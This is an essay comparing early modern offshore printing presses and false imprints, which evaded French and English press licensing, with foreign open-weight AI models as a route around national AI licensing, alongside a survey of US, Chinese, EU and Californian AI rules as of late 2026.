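# Offshore presses and foreign open-weight models as routes around national restrictions

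## How press licenses and AI model controls work

Offshore presses were printing houses that printed for readers in a country whose government had no power over the printers. From the 1500s to the 1780s, presses in the Netherlands, Geneva and Neuchâtel supplied France and England with books that nobody could get licensed there. Foreign open-weight AI models are similar. A developer in one country publishes its model as a file, and people in another country download and run it, whatever their own government has decided about such models. The comparison bears on whether one country can license AI if others do not. Answering that requires some knowledge of what the old licenses were and which AI rules work the same way today.

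### Press licensing in France and England

A printer needed a press license, or official permission, before printing a book. The French crown claimed the power to grant these licenses in the sixteenth century. The 1566 Edict of Moulins required writers and printers to submit texts to the crown before circulating them, as Caroline Ball explains in *Item of the month*, a post for Durham University Library.

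By the eighteenth century the book administration (Direction de la librairie) did this work under the chancellor, who headed the royal justice system. An author or bookseller handed in the manuscript, and the administration passed it to a royal censor, usually a scholar, doctor or clergyman who knew the subject. In the later decades of the century there were more than a hundred of these censors. The censor might ask for cuts. He then either refused the book or signed an approbation, a short statement that he had found nothing in it to prevent its printing. With an approbation, the bookseller could obtain a privilege, register it with the Paris booksellers' guild and print the text of the privilege in the book.

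A privilege licensed a book and also gave its holder the exclusive right to print it for a number of years, so anyone else in France who reprinted it was making a pirated edition.

Many books fell between full approval and a ban. An official might think a work harmless, or want French printers to have the business, but not want the king's seal on it. The administration gave these books tacit permission, unofficial leave to sell, and its clerks entered the titles in a register of books supposedly printed abroad. Full approval could also be withdrawn. In 1758 the philosopher Claude-Adrien Helvétius obtained a privilege for *De l'esprit*, a materialist account of the mind. The crown revoked it within weeks, after an outcry at court and in the church, and the following year the Paris parlement, the city's high court, ordered the book burned. The book police handled day-to-day enforcement. According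 to Caroline Ball, they monitored imports, seized contraband and destroyed copies of banned books. The courts could impose the death penalty in severe cases.

England relied on the printers' guild to control the press. The Stationers' Company, which received its royal charter in 1557, held a near monopoly on printing and could search workshops. In 1586 the Star Chamber, a court of royal councillors and judges that sat without a jury, confined printing to London and one press each at Oxford and Cambridge, and put the Archbishop of Canterbury and the Bishop of London in charge of licensing most books. A 1637 decree tightened these rules. Parliament abolished the Star Chamber in 1641, but it disliked the surge in pamphlets that followed and reintroduced licensing on its own authority in 1643.

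The Licensing Act of 1662 made the system law and divided the review of books by subject. Senior judges reviewed law books, the secretaries of state reviewed history and politics, and the archbishop or the bishop reviewed divinity, medicine and philosophy. The Act also limited the number of master printers to twenty (Paris capped its printing houses at 36 from 1686) and contained clauses on imported books. It lapsed in 1679, Parliament revived it in 1685, and it expired in 1695. After that, English printers no longer needed permission to publish, though the government could still prosecute for seditious libel after a book was published.

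In both countries, officials could enforce the controls only on people and equipment within their reach. They could fine a printer who worked without a license, close his shop or break up his press, but they could not do this to a printer in Amsterdam.

### Weights, open models and hosting

A trained AI model is a file of numbers called weights. Training sets these numbers through repeated small corrections over enormous amounts of text and other data. For the most capable models, this takes large data centers and a great deal of money. Running the finished model takes far less computing power and money, and the file size gives a rough idea of the hardware needed. At one byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights fills about 8 gigabytes and runs on a good laptop, while a model with a trillion weights fills about a terabyte and needs a server with that much fast memory.

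The developer of a closed model keeps the model file, and users reach the model through the company's app or through an API, an interface that lets other software send requests. The developer can monitor the traffic, refuse requests, and cut off a customer or a whole country. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 are closed models. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the file for anyone to download, as the Chinese company Moonshot did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Hogue-Spears, in *China's "Mythos moment" is coming. Its release gate is already built*, places Kimi K3 near the top of the benchmarks for coding and agentic tasks. The developer cannot recall a published file, and anyone who has it can copy it, run it where the developer can't monitor it, or fine-tune it, which means training it a little further to change its behavior, including what it refuses to do.

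Hosting means running a model on servers and selling access to it. Only the developer of a closed model, or a partner it chooses, can host that model. Anyone with enough hardware can host an open-weight model, subject to the developer's terms, so an American firm can use a Chinese model on American servers without sending anything to China. A draft statute by the policy analyst Dean W. Ball sorts these arrangements by "distribution mode": open-weights release, open-source release (which adds the code and the training data), hosted inference, and distribution on the user's own device. A single model can be distributed in several of these ways at once. The draft also counts a person who substantially modifies a model's weights as the developer of the modified version, which would give a regulator someone at home to hold responsible even when the original developer is abroad.

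### What counts as AI licensing in December 2026

For AI, a license is official permission that a developer needs before releasing a model. An order that requires government approval before a developer supplies a model to certain people also counts. Few current rules are licenses by that definition. Most require tests, reports or audits and let the company decide whether to release the model.

| Rule or proposal | Status in December 2026 | Does release need prior permission? |
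| --- | --- | --- |
| US Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | In effect; participation is voluntary | No |
| US export-control orders on supplying models | Compulsory; the government used one in June 2026 | Yes, while an order lasts |
| Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities (US, September 2026) | Voluntary pledge by six companies | No |
| California's SB 53 | In force | No |
| China's Interim Measures on generative AI services (2023) | In force | Yes, for services to the public |
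| EU AI Act, duties on general-purpose models | In force | No |
| MONITOR Act (US) | Bill | Yes |
| FRONTIER Act, revised (US) | Bill | No, but the government could block a model |
| SAFE AI Act (US) | Discussion draft | No general license, but the government could block a model |

The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the executive order of June 2, is the basis for the US federal review of AI models. It directs agencies to build a classified benchmark of models' hacking abilities, and the director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer may then give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before giving it to other trusted partners, and may choose those partners together with officials. Under Section 3(c), nothing in this scheme authorizes a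 "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement".

On August 3 the White House announced that the framework was final but disclosed neither the document nor the testing metrics (Wang, 2026, *White House finalizes voluntary AI testing framework, keeps details under wraps*). The framework was still unpublished on September 10 (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*). Three people close to the talks said it would not apply to open-weight models (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026, *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost 'open' models*). Two people who attended the August 4 meeting confirmed this to the Chinese press, but said officials were leaving such models out for now (Gao Ya 高雅, 2026, *白宫召集AI巨头闭门会，美版AI模型监管框架确定了？*). If these accounts are right, the American review covers closed models but not open-weight models, which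 cross borders most easily.

The review may not be fully voluntary in practice. On June 26 OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to a preview for trusted partners, at the government's request, and released it broadly on July 9 after more testing. Hogue-Spears quotes a White House official as saying that "no such permission is required or granted". Gao, however, reports that officials approved preview users one by one, and cites Jessica Ji of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, who thinks a company cannot realistically refuse once the White House considers a model a national security risk. The government also has binding powers. In June the Commerce Department used export-control law to bar foreign nationals from two Anthropic models for 18 days. *How the US and China Can Step Back from the Battle* (MacCarthy, 2026) calls the result a de facto licensing regime. That seems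 fair while an order like Commerce's is in place, though the June 2 order on its own is not a license.

The September pledge is weaker. Duball describes it in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* as self-regulation through independent audits and internal controls. The six signatories have since agreed to hire outside auditors by December 31, 2026 and to have minimum internal standards by January 31, 2027, but Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. California's SB 53 is compulsory. It requires large developers to publish their safety frameworks and report serious incidents to the state, but no developer needs approval to release a model there. Ziosi and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that California's choices in implementing the law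 will matter well beyond the state.

Congress may change this. Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026) identify three serious proposals in *The strongest AI bills yet*. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Only the MONITOR Act would require approval before any advanced model is released, and they call it a full licensing regime. Senator Adam Schiff announced it on December 3 in a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside AI companies to test models even before internal use. Its emergency power to halt a model would take effect almost immediately, but most of its other measures would not apply for 18 months. The revised FRONTIER Act contains no binding federal safety standards.

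A license requirement bars a model's release until the regulator approves it, whereas a power to block allows the release unless the regulator acts.

These proposals target a small number of companies. *Congress Moves at Tech Pace: The FRONTIER Act* summarizes the July version of that bill, which covered developers that train a model with more than 10^26 computing operations. It put heavier duties on those with $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in AI development spending over three years. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) describes a Senate draft that combines a power to block models with a clause overriding state AI laws. The three proposals that Hashim and colleagues compare would leave stronger state laws in force.

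China comes closest to having a standing license, but it applies to services. Under the Interim Measures of 2023, a company whose public AI service could shape opinion or mobilize people must pass a government security assessment and file its algorithm before launch. Hogue-Spears reports 346 registered services by April 2025. Baidu opened its chatbot, Ernie Bot, to the public 16 days after the measures took effect. The measures do not cover research or internal tools. On this reading, a Chinese developer that publishes weights without running a service for the Chinese public does not have to meet these requirements.

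The European Union regulates general-purpose AI models but does not approve them in advance. Since August 2025 the AI Act has required their developers to keep technical documentation, inform the companies that build on their models, follow a copyright policy and publish a summary of their training data. The Act presumes that models trained with more than 10^25 operations carry "systemic risk", and their developers must also notify the European Commission, test for and reduce serious risks, and report incidents. Developers of open-weight models are exempt from some of the documentation duties unless their model is in this class. The Commission gained its enforcement powers in August 2026, including the power to fine developers and demand a model's withdrawal.

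### Three conditions for a route around a restriction

People can get around a national restriction when someone outside the jurisdiction makes the restricted thing, it gets in, and people inside can use it. An Amsterdam printer's books meet these conditions if they cross the French border and reach a Parisian who can read and pay for them. A Beijing developer's model meets them if an American company can download it and has a suitable server. The last condition is easy to overlook, but a terabyte of model weights is of little use to someone who has neither a machine to run the model nor a host to run it for them.

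An illegal press inside the country fails the first condition because it is within the state's reach, and ordinary policing can end it however well its owners hide it. In 1588 and 1589, a secret press in England printed the Martin Marprelate tracts, which ridiculed the bishops. Its crew moved it from house to house, but the authorities seized it near Manchester. A foreign address on the title page makes no difference. Caroline Ball thinks that some books "printed in Cologne" probably came from Paris, which would mean an illegal press at home printed them.

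A banned foreign app that runs on the foreign company's own servers is a harder case, because people inside the country can still use it. American closed models are popular with Chinese researchers and company experts, who reach them through proxies abroad. According to MacCarthy, the Chinese authorities implicitly tolerated this until they began telling people to uninstall Anthropic's products. The model's answers enter China but its weights stay in the United States, so the second condition fails. The developer or its government can therefore shut the service off, and the Chinese authorities can block the connection, whereas no one could remotely disable a smuggled book once a reader had it.

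In January 2025 Italy's data-protection authority moved to block the chatbot app of DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. But DeepSeek had also published the weights of its main models, so anyone in Italy with the hardware could still download and run them.

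## Offshore presses in the Netherlands, Geneva and Neuchâtel

To supply France or England from abroad, a printer needed a government that left him alone, skilled workers, paper, credit and customers across the border. The licensing systems created those customers. Privileges kept book prices high in France, and when a censor refused a book, no printer in the kingdom could legally sell it to the readers who wanted it. Neither privileges nor refusals had any force abroad. Inderwildi (2012), in *Les réseaux commerciaux d'une presse périphérique à l'aube de la Révolution*, points out that a privilege applied only in the state that issued it and that there was no international copyright law. A printer in Leiden or Lausanne who copied a Paris bestseller broke no law where he lived.

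By the eighteenth century such printers had shops most of the way around France. *The Business of Books*, historian Andrew Pettegree's History Today review of Robert Darnton's book on pirate publishing, describes a "fertile crescent" of cities from Amsterdam to Avignon. Inderwildi cites an estimate that after 1750 half or more of all French books may have come from outside the kingdom. The foreign printers had allies in France's provincial booksellers, who had good reason to buy abroad because Paris booksellers held most of the valuable privileges.

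### The Dutch Republic

The Dutch Republic was a union of seven provinces. Its central assembly, the States General, handled war and foreign affairs but little else, and in Holland, the richest province, the cities held most of the power. Hoftijzer, in *The Dutch Republic, Centre of the European Book Trade*, traces much of the printers' freedom to this arrangement. The States General and the provinces regularly banned seditious and blasphemous books, but city magistrates had to enforce the bans, and they often had reason not to, either because they agreed with the book or because they knew what the trade was worth to their city. In Amsterdam, the map publisher Willem Jansz Blaeu produced many Catholic church books for Dutch Catholics and for export. The Reformed church council complained repeatedly, but the magistrates left him alone.

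Often they could not have done much anyway, because the cities had too many printers to check, and a printer could hide behind a false imprint or use worn type that nobody could trace to him. Even the Republic's own privileges were weak. In 1635 the States General granted the widow of its official printer the privilege for the new Dutch Bible it had sponsored, but other publishers reprinted the Bible openly with the support of their city governments.

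In the decades around 1600, Protestant printers and booksellers fled the Spanish-ruled southern Netherlands and brought their skills north. Most came from Antwerp, which had been the region's printing capital. Leiden's new university was so eager for a printer that in 1579 it promised to pay for Willem Sylvius's move from Antwerp. More refugees came after 1685, when Louis XIV ended toleration of French Protestants, the Huguenots. Many of the printers among them set up in Amsterdam and The Hague and published in French, just as French was replacing Latin as the language of educated Europe.

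Money and materials were also easy to get. Hoftijzer puts average interest rates at about 5 percent, which mattered because publishers had capital tied up in unsold books. Dutch merchants bought much of their paper in south-western France, where they had invested heavily in mills, so some of the books that Dutch printers smuggled into France were probably printed on French paper. When those imports stopped late in the century, new Dutch mills soon met the demand.

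The national bibliography that Hoftijzer cites lists over 67,000 titles for the seventeenth century, a third of them from Amsterdam. Van Stipriaan (2019), in *How Amsterdam Became the Bookshop of the World*, reports a much larger estimate by the historians Andrew Pettegree and Arthur der Weduwen: at least 350,000 items, including newspapers, pamphlets and official documents, and more than 300 million copies. Most of this was ordinary, lawful printing. The most profitable reprints of foreign titles were Bibles, classical texts, and French novels and plays, according to Bibliopolis' *Copyright and piracy*. Around 1650 the Elzevier firm of Leiden and Amsterdam flooded Paris with cheap, well-printed copies of authors such as Corneille. People said it had spies in Paris printing houses who sent proofs to Holland so that its copy could come out before the original.

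Hoftijzer thinks Dutch dominance depended partly on the temporary weakness of the Republic's neighbors and faded as France, England and the German states recovered. Inderwildi notes that presses in western Switzerland rose as the Dutch declined. French readers still wanted foreign editions, so printing moved to other towns.

### Geneva

In the sixteenth century Geneva supplied France with books even though its council required printers to submit their texts for approval, much as the French crown did. The council was Protestant, so it approved books that the authorities in Paris burned. John Calvin, who led the city's church, was a French exile, and so were many of its printers. Robert Estienne, printer to the French king, moved there around 1550 after years of conflict with the Paris theologians over his Bibles. The bookseller Laurent de Normandie, another refugee, financed Protestant books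 and sent peddlers into France with them. When he died in 1569 he had nearly 35,000 volumes in stock. The French crown banned all books from Geneva in 1551, but the city's output kept growing for another decade.

Two centuries later, the books Geneva exported matched the city's beliefs much less closely. The Cramer brothers were Voltaire's main publishers, and their business continued even though their own government disliked much of what he wrote. The council condemned his novel *Candide* within weeks of its publication in 1759 and had his *Philosophical Dictionary* burned in 1764. It also burned Rousseau's *Social Contract* and *Émile* in 1762, although Rousseau was a citizen.

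Genevans sometimes needed an offshore press themselves. In 1780 the city's courts opened a criminal file on a printed account of a family lawsuit involving the patrician Théodore Rilliet de Saussure. Two years later he had a further attack on his opponents printed in Neuchâtel.

### Neuchâtel and the STN

Neuchâtel was a principality of about 800 square kilometers and 35,000 people in the Jura mountains near the French border. From 1707 its prince was the king of Prussia, who ruled from afar through governors who were seldom there. *L'édition neuchâteloise au siècle des Lumières* (Darnton, Rychner and Schlup, 2002) describes a conservative local elite that ran everything else and a strict company of Protestant pastors. The town had employed a censor since 1733 and the prince's officials had their own, so printers dealt with two censors who answered to different authorities. *Acteurs et réseaux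 commerciaux dans la librairie d'Ancien Régime* (Inderwildi, 2010) adds that neighboring Bern and France also watched the town's presses closely.

Four townsmen founded the Société typographique de Neuchâtel (STN) in July 1769. Frédéric-Samuel Ostervald, the dominant partner, was 56 and the town's banneret, an officer who defended the burghers' rights on its executive council. Jean-Elie Bertrand, soon to be his son-in-law, was a pastor and teacher. Samuel Fauche was a bookseller and the only one who knew the book trade. Jonas-Pierre Berthoud, a writing master, left within about a year. None was a printer. They bought three presses, the rest of a printing shop and the rights to two local periodicals for 3,700 livres. That was about five to seven years' pay for an STN typesetter or pressman, who earned 500 to 800 livres a year.

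The printers' oath required them to show everything to the censors, but the town relaxed the rule for the new firm, which had only to show the town's censor a proof of any book that did not concern the government. Darnton and colleagues suspect that Ostervald's position had something to do with this.

The STN had four presses and about twenty workers by the end of 1770, and eleven presses running at its peak in the late 1770s. About 120 workers passed through the shop between 1769 and 1773, from Switzerland, France, Germany and what is now Belgium, and most stayed only a few months. Labor was not especially cheap. To get a reliable foreman, the directors had to hire one away from a Paris printer at 1,200 livres a year, about what a schoolmaster earned.

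The firm saved money elsewhere by seldom paying authors, using ordinary paper and small formats, and leaving out the pictures. It twice reprinted the explorer Bougainville's account of his voyage round the world, a handsome Paris quarto with fine plates, as a plain small book. Inderwildi quotes a remark by Malesherbes, who ran the French book administration from 1750 to 1763, that the Germans, Dutch and Swiss would rather copy French books than buy them, because French booksellers charged too much.

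The STN's directors tried to print only what they could sell. In 1769 they wrote to 187 booksellers across Europe. Of the 64 in France, 29 became regular contacts, as did one of the 13 in Britain. Later they had agents in Paris who reported which new books were selling and whether the police were likely to interfere. In May 1781 one of these agents, Quandet de Lachenal, advised against reprinting the abbé Raynal's history of European colonies, because the government had sent strict orders to the frontiers to keep the book out and the Paris booksellers he had consulted were nervous. The STN started a book only after it had placed some of the copies with booksellers, and it set the print run, usually 1,000 to 2,500, according to the orders. By the end it had corresponded with 2,376 people, 903 of them in Switzerland and 864 in France.

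Swapping books let a small firm offer a large catalog. The STN would print, say, 1,000 copies of a novel and trade a quarter or a half of them, counted in printed sheets, for another printer's travel book. Each firm then had more titles to sell and fewer copies of its own at risk of going unsold. By 1785 the STN had nearly 800 works in stock but had printed at most 100 of them itself. Its partners included the typographical society of Bern and the publishers of Lausanne and Geneva. The Paris and offshore trades were not always enemies, and the STN also worked with the leading Paris publisher, Charles-Joseph Panckoucke, on a cheap edition of the *Encyclopédie*, the French reference work.

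Burrows and Curran, in *How Swiss was the Société Typographique de Neuchâtel*, used the accounts of the firm (STN) to trace more than 400,000 books it sent out. Swiss customers, including those in Geneva, took 39 percent and French customers just under 37 percent. Some of the books sent to Geneva and Lausanne certainly traveled further, so the French share is a minimum. The STN did not sell only to France, and historians disagree about how typical it was of offshore publishers.

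### Pirated editions and banned books

These firms dealt in both pirated editions of legal French books and banned books. Pettegree warns against confusing the two trades, which is easy to do because the banned books are more interesting to read about.

The STN's own presses mainly produced pirated editions. History of Information's *The French Book Trade in Enlightenment Europe Project* counts about 220 STN publications and describes the majority as counterfeit or pirated. Darnton and colleagues estimate 220 to 250 titles and say that most were reprints. Not every reprint was a piracy, however. The STN also printed Bibles and sermons for Protestants, took paid commissions from authors, and produced the *Encyclopédie* jointly with Panckoucke. Its list included many novels, plays, travel books, textbooks and manuals, such as Beaumarchais's *The Barber of Seville* and a chemistry dictionary.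 The founders had promised in their first circular to avoid polemical writing.

They soon broke that promise, but mostly as wholesalers. The STN got banned books through swaps and offered them to trusted booksellers on a separate slip, keeping them out of its printed catalog. Burrows and Curran found that in 1776 and early 1777 it took 825 copies of a scandalous life of Madame du Barry, the last mistress of Louis XV, from the Lausanne publisher François Grasset, who had probably printed it.

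Other Neuchâtel firms took more risks. Fauche set up his own press after the STN pushed him out, and published an attack on despotism by the comte de Mirabeau, then a state prisoner. François Mallet, an associate of a firm run by Fauche's eldest son, later admitted to paying Mirabeau 150 louis (3,600 livres) for a book against arrest by royal order. This was almost as much as the STN had paid for its first printing shop. A publisher would only pay that much if he expected a banned original to sell very well.

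Pirated books could meet as much trouble at the French border as seditious ones. The STN's most ambitious project apart from the *Encyclopédie* was a cheaper version of the Paris Academy of Sciences' illustrated descriptions of crafts and trades. Bertrand improved it, adding Swiss and German methods and a new section on peat cutting. Nothing in it would have offended a censor, but the Academy, and later a Paris bookseller, held the French privilege and refused to let the Swiss edition in. An STN agent lobbied for more than seven years, and the firm appealed to the keeper of the seals, the director of the book trade and the foreign minister. In 1781 it sent about 65 sets to French subscribers anyway, and officials seized them at Dijon. Ostervald complained that no impious book had ever suffered such persecution.

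French readers who bought Neuchâtel editions usually did so because they cost less than Paris ones, and ending censorship alone would not have removed that reason. A company may likewise run a foreign open-weight model because it is cheap, whatever its own government has licensed. The size of an offshore trade is therefore a poor measure of how many people are evading a ban.

The STN also pirated the work of one of its own clients. Jacques-Pierre Brissot, a future leader of the French Revolution, paid the firm to print his early books. When he visited in 1782, he found bales of his first work in the warehouse, from extra copies that the firm had printed to sell for itself. The directors told him they had done it to spread his reputation.

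The pirates' worst competitors were often other pirates. When Voltaire and Rousseau died in 1778, several firms rushed out collected editions, and the market could not absorb them. Pettegree blames this kind of unsold stock for the crash of 1783, which ruined many offshore publishers, including the STN. Darnton and colleagues give more weight to a French order of June 1783 that required every bale of foreign books to pass through Paris, whatever its destination. The two causes are hard to separate, because a firm with full warehouses and much of its capital in one expensive set was less able to withstand losing its best market. By the autumn of 1784 the STN was 75,000 livres short. It closed its printing shop in 1789 and sold off stock for some years afterward.

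### Presses that printed for England

The English trade began with a translation of the Bible. Since 1409 church law in England had forbidden anyone to translate scripture without a bishop's approval, and the bishop of London would not support the scholar William Tyndale. Tyndale went to Germany and in 1525 began printing his New Testament in Cologne, where a Catholic opponent found out and persuaded the city council to stop the work. He escaped up the Rhine with the printed sheets and finished the book in Worms in 1526. Merchants then shipped copies to England in bales of cloth.

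Within months the Antwerp printer Christoffel van Ruremund brought out a reprint without Tyndale's involvement, and more followed. English bishops accounted for some of the demand, as the archbishop of Canterbury spent about £66 in 1527 buying copies to destroy. Tyndale had printed the text because he thought English people should read the Bible, a cause he later died for, while van Ruremund reprinted it because he saw that it sold.

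Most exile presses after Tyndale's belonged to churches. Protestants who fled from Queen Mary in the 1550s settled in Geneva, where their congregation paid for a new English Bible with explanatory notes, published in 1560. It became the favorite household Bible in England, and English printers were producing it by 1576. Catholics went into exile in turn after Elizabeth I restored Protestantism. William Allen founded an English college at Douai and moved it for a time to Rheims, and its priests published a Catholic New Testament in 1582. They had also translated the Old Testament, but could not afford to print it until 1609 and 1610. English Jesuits also ran a press at Saint-Omer, then under Spanish rule.

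Puritans, who wanted a more thoroughly reformed Church of England, printed books in Dutch cities. Giles Thorp printed in Amsterdam for a congregation that had left the English church altogether. In Leiden, William Brewster, an elder of the congregation that later sent settlers to America on the *Mayflower*, ran a small press from about 1617 with money from Thomas Brewer, a wealthy sympathizer. They produced about twenty books, in English and Latin.

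Commercial printers took over wherever these books had many readers. According to Hoftijzer, English exiles in Amsterdam and Leiden were among the first to print English Bibles, and Dutch firms soon followed because the profits were good. London's Bible monopoly kept prices high. At his trial in 1644, Archbishop William Laud defended his measures against the Amsterdam Bibles by saying they were better printed, on better paper, and still cheaper after the cost of shipping. In the last decades of the century Joseph Athias, a Jewish printer, and Susanna Schippers, a Catholic widow, together made English Bibles in enormous numbers. Athias boasted that he had supplied every milkmaid in England. The title pages of these Bibles carried the names of two royal printers in London who had died many years earlier.

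Profit made the trade harder to stop. An exile press depended on a few committed people and one set of type, so a single raid could end it. It could also print books that lost money, which no commercial firm would do for long. The Bible trade had many suppliers, and when one dropped out, another could profit by replacing it. The 1637 Star Chamber decree on printing banned the import of English-language books, but Athias was still selling his Bibles to England decades later.

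### When a foreign government complained

Governments that could not punish a foreign printer could complain to the state where he worked, and sometimes this succeeded. In late 1526 John Hackett, the English envoy in the Low Countries, demanded action against van Ruremund's New Testament. The Antwerp magistrates did not want to condemn a book on the word of foreign judges, and asked what heresies it contained. Early in 1527 the authorities burned copies in Antwerp and Bergen op Zoom, but van Ruremund went on printing.

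In Paris in 1584, the English ambassador, Sir Edward Stafford, had the exile Richard Verstegan jailed for publishing pictures of the execution of English Catholics. The pope's envoy helped to get him out. James I had less success in Brussels over *Corona Regia*, a Latin satire on him from 1615. His agent there, William Trumbull, spent years pursuing the case and came to suspect a professor at Leuven. The Catholic rulers of the southern Netherlands never punished the professor.

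The pursuit of the Leiden press in 1619 went further than any of these. Brewster's shop had printed *Perth Assembly*, an attack by the Scottish minister David Calderwood on the bishops' ceremonies that James was imposing on the Church of Scotland. Sir Dudley Carleton, the English ambassador at The Hague, obtained a copy in July, traced it to Brewster and pressed the Dutch authorities to arrest him. The timing was good, because the Republic had just come through a religious and political crisis in which James had supported the winning side, and Hoftijzer lists 1618 and 1619 among the few periods when the Dutch seriously tried to control their press.

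In September the Leiden bailiff announced that he had caught Brewster, but he had arrested Brewer by mistake. Carleton reported that the bailiff was drunk. The authorities sealed the type they found in Brewer's house. Brewer was enrolled at the university, which had its own court for its members and would not hand him over unconditionally. It eventually agreed to let him travel to England for questioning, on condition that the king did not punish him and paid for his return. James kept to these terms. Brewster stayed hidden and sailed on the *Mayflower* the next year.

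So the ambassador did shut the press down permanently, but he got neither the printer nor a conviction. In quieter times diplomats got less. Hoftijzer reports that when they protested about offensive pamphlets and newspapers, Dutch officials advised them not to make a fuss, since that would only draw attention to the publication.

A government that tried to find a printer could fail. In April 1689 officials in Brussels tried to find out who had printed a French translation of a tract defending James II, the English king whom William of Orange had just replaced. Adam and Meunier's *Une enquête de police dans les milieux du livre à Bruxelles* follows the inquiry from shop to shop. Almost every printer said the tract came from a Brussels press, and almost every one said he could not tell which, because they all used the same typefaces. After five days of questioning, the council gave up and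 decided to suppress the tract quietly.

In January 1561 the French crown also complained to Geneva, blaming preachers and pamphlets from the city for the unrest in France. The council replied that it had sent nobody to cause trouble. In 1782 France joined Bern and Sardinia in sending troops to put down a revolt in Geneva. The settlement that followed closed the political clubs and restricted what people could publish about the city's government.

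Neuchâtel was smaller and gave way more easily. In 1692, while a French noble family still ruled the principality, the French ambassador complained about pamphlets against France. The town expelled the printer, Jean Pistorius, wrote to the ambassador to apologize, and promised to make its printers swear to publish nothing that could offend monarchs. Pistorius's successor, Jean-Jacques Schmid, lasted until 1696, when France objected to his selling a pamphlet called *The Art of Assassinating Kings*. These cases led to the oath that the STN's directors took in 1769, which forbade anything that might bring the council a reproach from foreign or neighboring powers.

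The censors applied the rule to protect the town from complaints. They agreed to let the STN reprint Voltaire's *Questions sur l'Encyclopédie* on condition that it sold no copies in the principality. They set a similar condition for *Système de la nature*, a defense of atheism by the baron d'Holbach that the Paris parlement had condemned in 1770, and told the firm to leave Neuchâtel off the title page. Between December 1770 and April 1771 the STN printed 500 copies for a Brussels bookseller and about 1,160 more for customers in Switzerland and elsewhere. As a precaution, the directors added the French prosecutor's speech against the book.

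The local pastors found out in June 1771 and protested to the town and the prince's council. In July, Bern complained officially. Ostervald had to resign as banneret, and Bertrand lost his position as a minister. The council banned the book in August, and the authorities burned it in public in September. Voltaire asked Frederick II of Prussia, the principality's ruler, to give Ostervald a post, but the king admitted that he could not impose his will on his subjects there. Frederick's distance usually gave the printers more freedom, but this time it meant that he could not protect them.

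The firm survived, which Darnton and colleagues attribute to the standing of the two men. The directors decided not to print anything too strong themselves, but they kept selling the copies of *Système de la nature* left in the warehouse and soon began dealing in other publishers' banned books.

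## False imprints and AI models with concealed origins

The imprint is the part of a title page that gives the publisher, place and date. When the Neuchâtel censors let the STN print *Système de la nature*, they told the firm to leave the town's name off the imprint. Many printers went further and used a false imprint, which named an invented or untrue publisher or place. They sometimes did this to mislead customers rather than the police.

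### Invented, foreign and forged names

The most famous invented publisher is Pierre Marteau, or Peter Hammer, of Cologne. A collection of documents on the reign of Henri III of France has the imprint "Cologne, P. Du Marteau, 1660", but J. Elzevier printed it in Leiden, according to its entry in the Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands, *Recveil de diverses pieces, servans a l'histoire de Henry III*. The cataloguer of *L'apoticaire de qualité*, a 1670 Marteau title at Sir John Soane's Museum, thinks the Elzeviers probably made the name up. Other printers in the Netherlands, France and Germany soon borrowed it. Several hundred books appeared under the name over about two hundred years, according to the Deutsche Nationalbibliothek's *Pierre Marteau (Peter Hammer)*. Printers also gave Marteau a widow, heirs and a son-in-law called Adrien l'Enclume (Adrian Anvil), according to Riffaud's *La contrefaçon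 du théâtre français au XVIIe siècle*, a study of pirated French plays.

People in the trade knew that Marteau did not exist. The name still protected printers, because an ambassador or magistrate who tried to trace it looked for a nonexistent shop in Cologne. Since anyone could use the name, finding one printer who did was no help in finding the others.

A foreign address on a book printed at home hid the printer from the police. In 1744 a printer in Rouen issued *Tanastès*, an allegorical novel about Louis XV, under the imprint of Van der Slooten in The Hague. Weil (1982), in *Les ouvrages imprimés en France avec adresse Hollandaise (1728-1750)*, found very rare woodcut ornaments in it and suspects that the printer used them only once so that nobody could match them to his other books.

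Publishers who used false Dutch addresses usually had less to hide. The French administration stopped granting privileges to novels in 1737, but many novels still came out, usually with a Dutch address and apparently often with tacit permission. Weil thinks publishers in such cases were not trying to fool anyone, and that readers who believed the address did so more or less by accident.

Sometimes, though, the publisher did want to fool the reader. Montesquieu's *Considérations*, on the greatness and decline of the Romans, came out in May 1734 from Jacques Desbordes in Amsterdam. Officials stopped its sale in Paris, and replacement leaves were inserted into the book. In July a censor approved a Paris edition by the booksellers Huart and Clousier, dated 1735. Another version with the same date has Desbordes's Amsterdam imprint, but it differs from the Paris edition only in its title page,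 which has a Parisian ornament. One buyer, probably a contemporary, wrote in his copy of this version that it was the true edition and that the Paris one had cuts, although the two texts were the same. The false imprint helped sell a censored book to people who wanted an uncensored one, rather than protecting anyone.

Forging the name of a real publisher could protect the people who sold the book. The title page of one English Bible with the Geneva notes reads "Imprinted at London", by the deputies of Christopher Barker, printer to Queen Elizabeth, in 1599, but Jan Fredericksz Stam printed it in Amsterdam in 1633. Princeton University Library's *The Bible* and the Short-Title Catalogue Netherlands both give this origin and note that other copies of the same edition have an Amsterdam imprint. The copy in the University of Glasgow's *Embroidered Bible* (2006) has the false title pages but the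 real imprint at the end.

Stam himself was out of reach of the English authorities, so the false imprint mainly helped protect the merchants who shipped his Bibles and the London booksellers who stocked them. In England the right to print Bibles belonged to the King's Printer, Robert Barker, Christopher's son, though Cambridge's press also claimed it. With the Barker name on the front, a Dutch Bible could stand unnoticed among the legal ones in a shop. The old date also helped, because the Geneva notes had been less controversial under Elizabeth than in the 1630s.

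English officials detected some of the deception. In 1632 they jailed a man for importing Geneva Bibles, and the next year the ambassador, Sir William Boswell, reported two new printings from Amsterdam, one with a false title page. Stam continued to use the 1599 date. The Folger Shakespeare Library holds another of his "1599" editions, *The Bible*, which the cataloguers tentatively date to after 1640.

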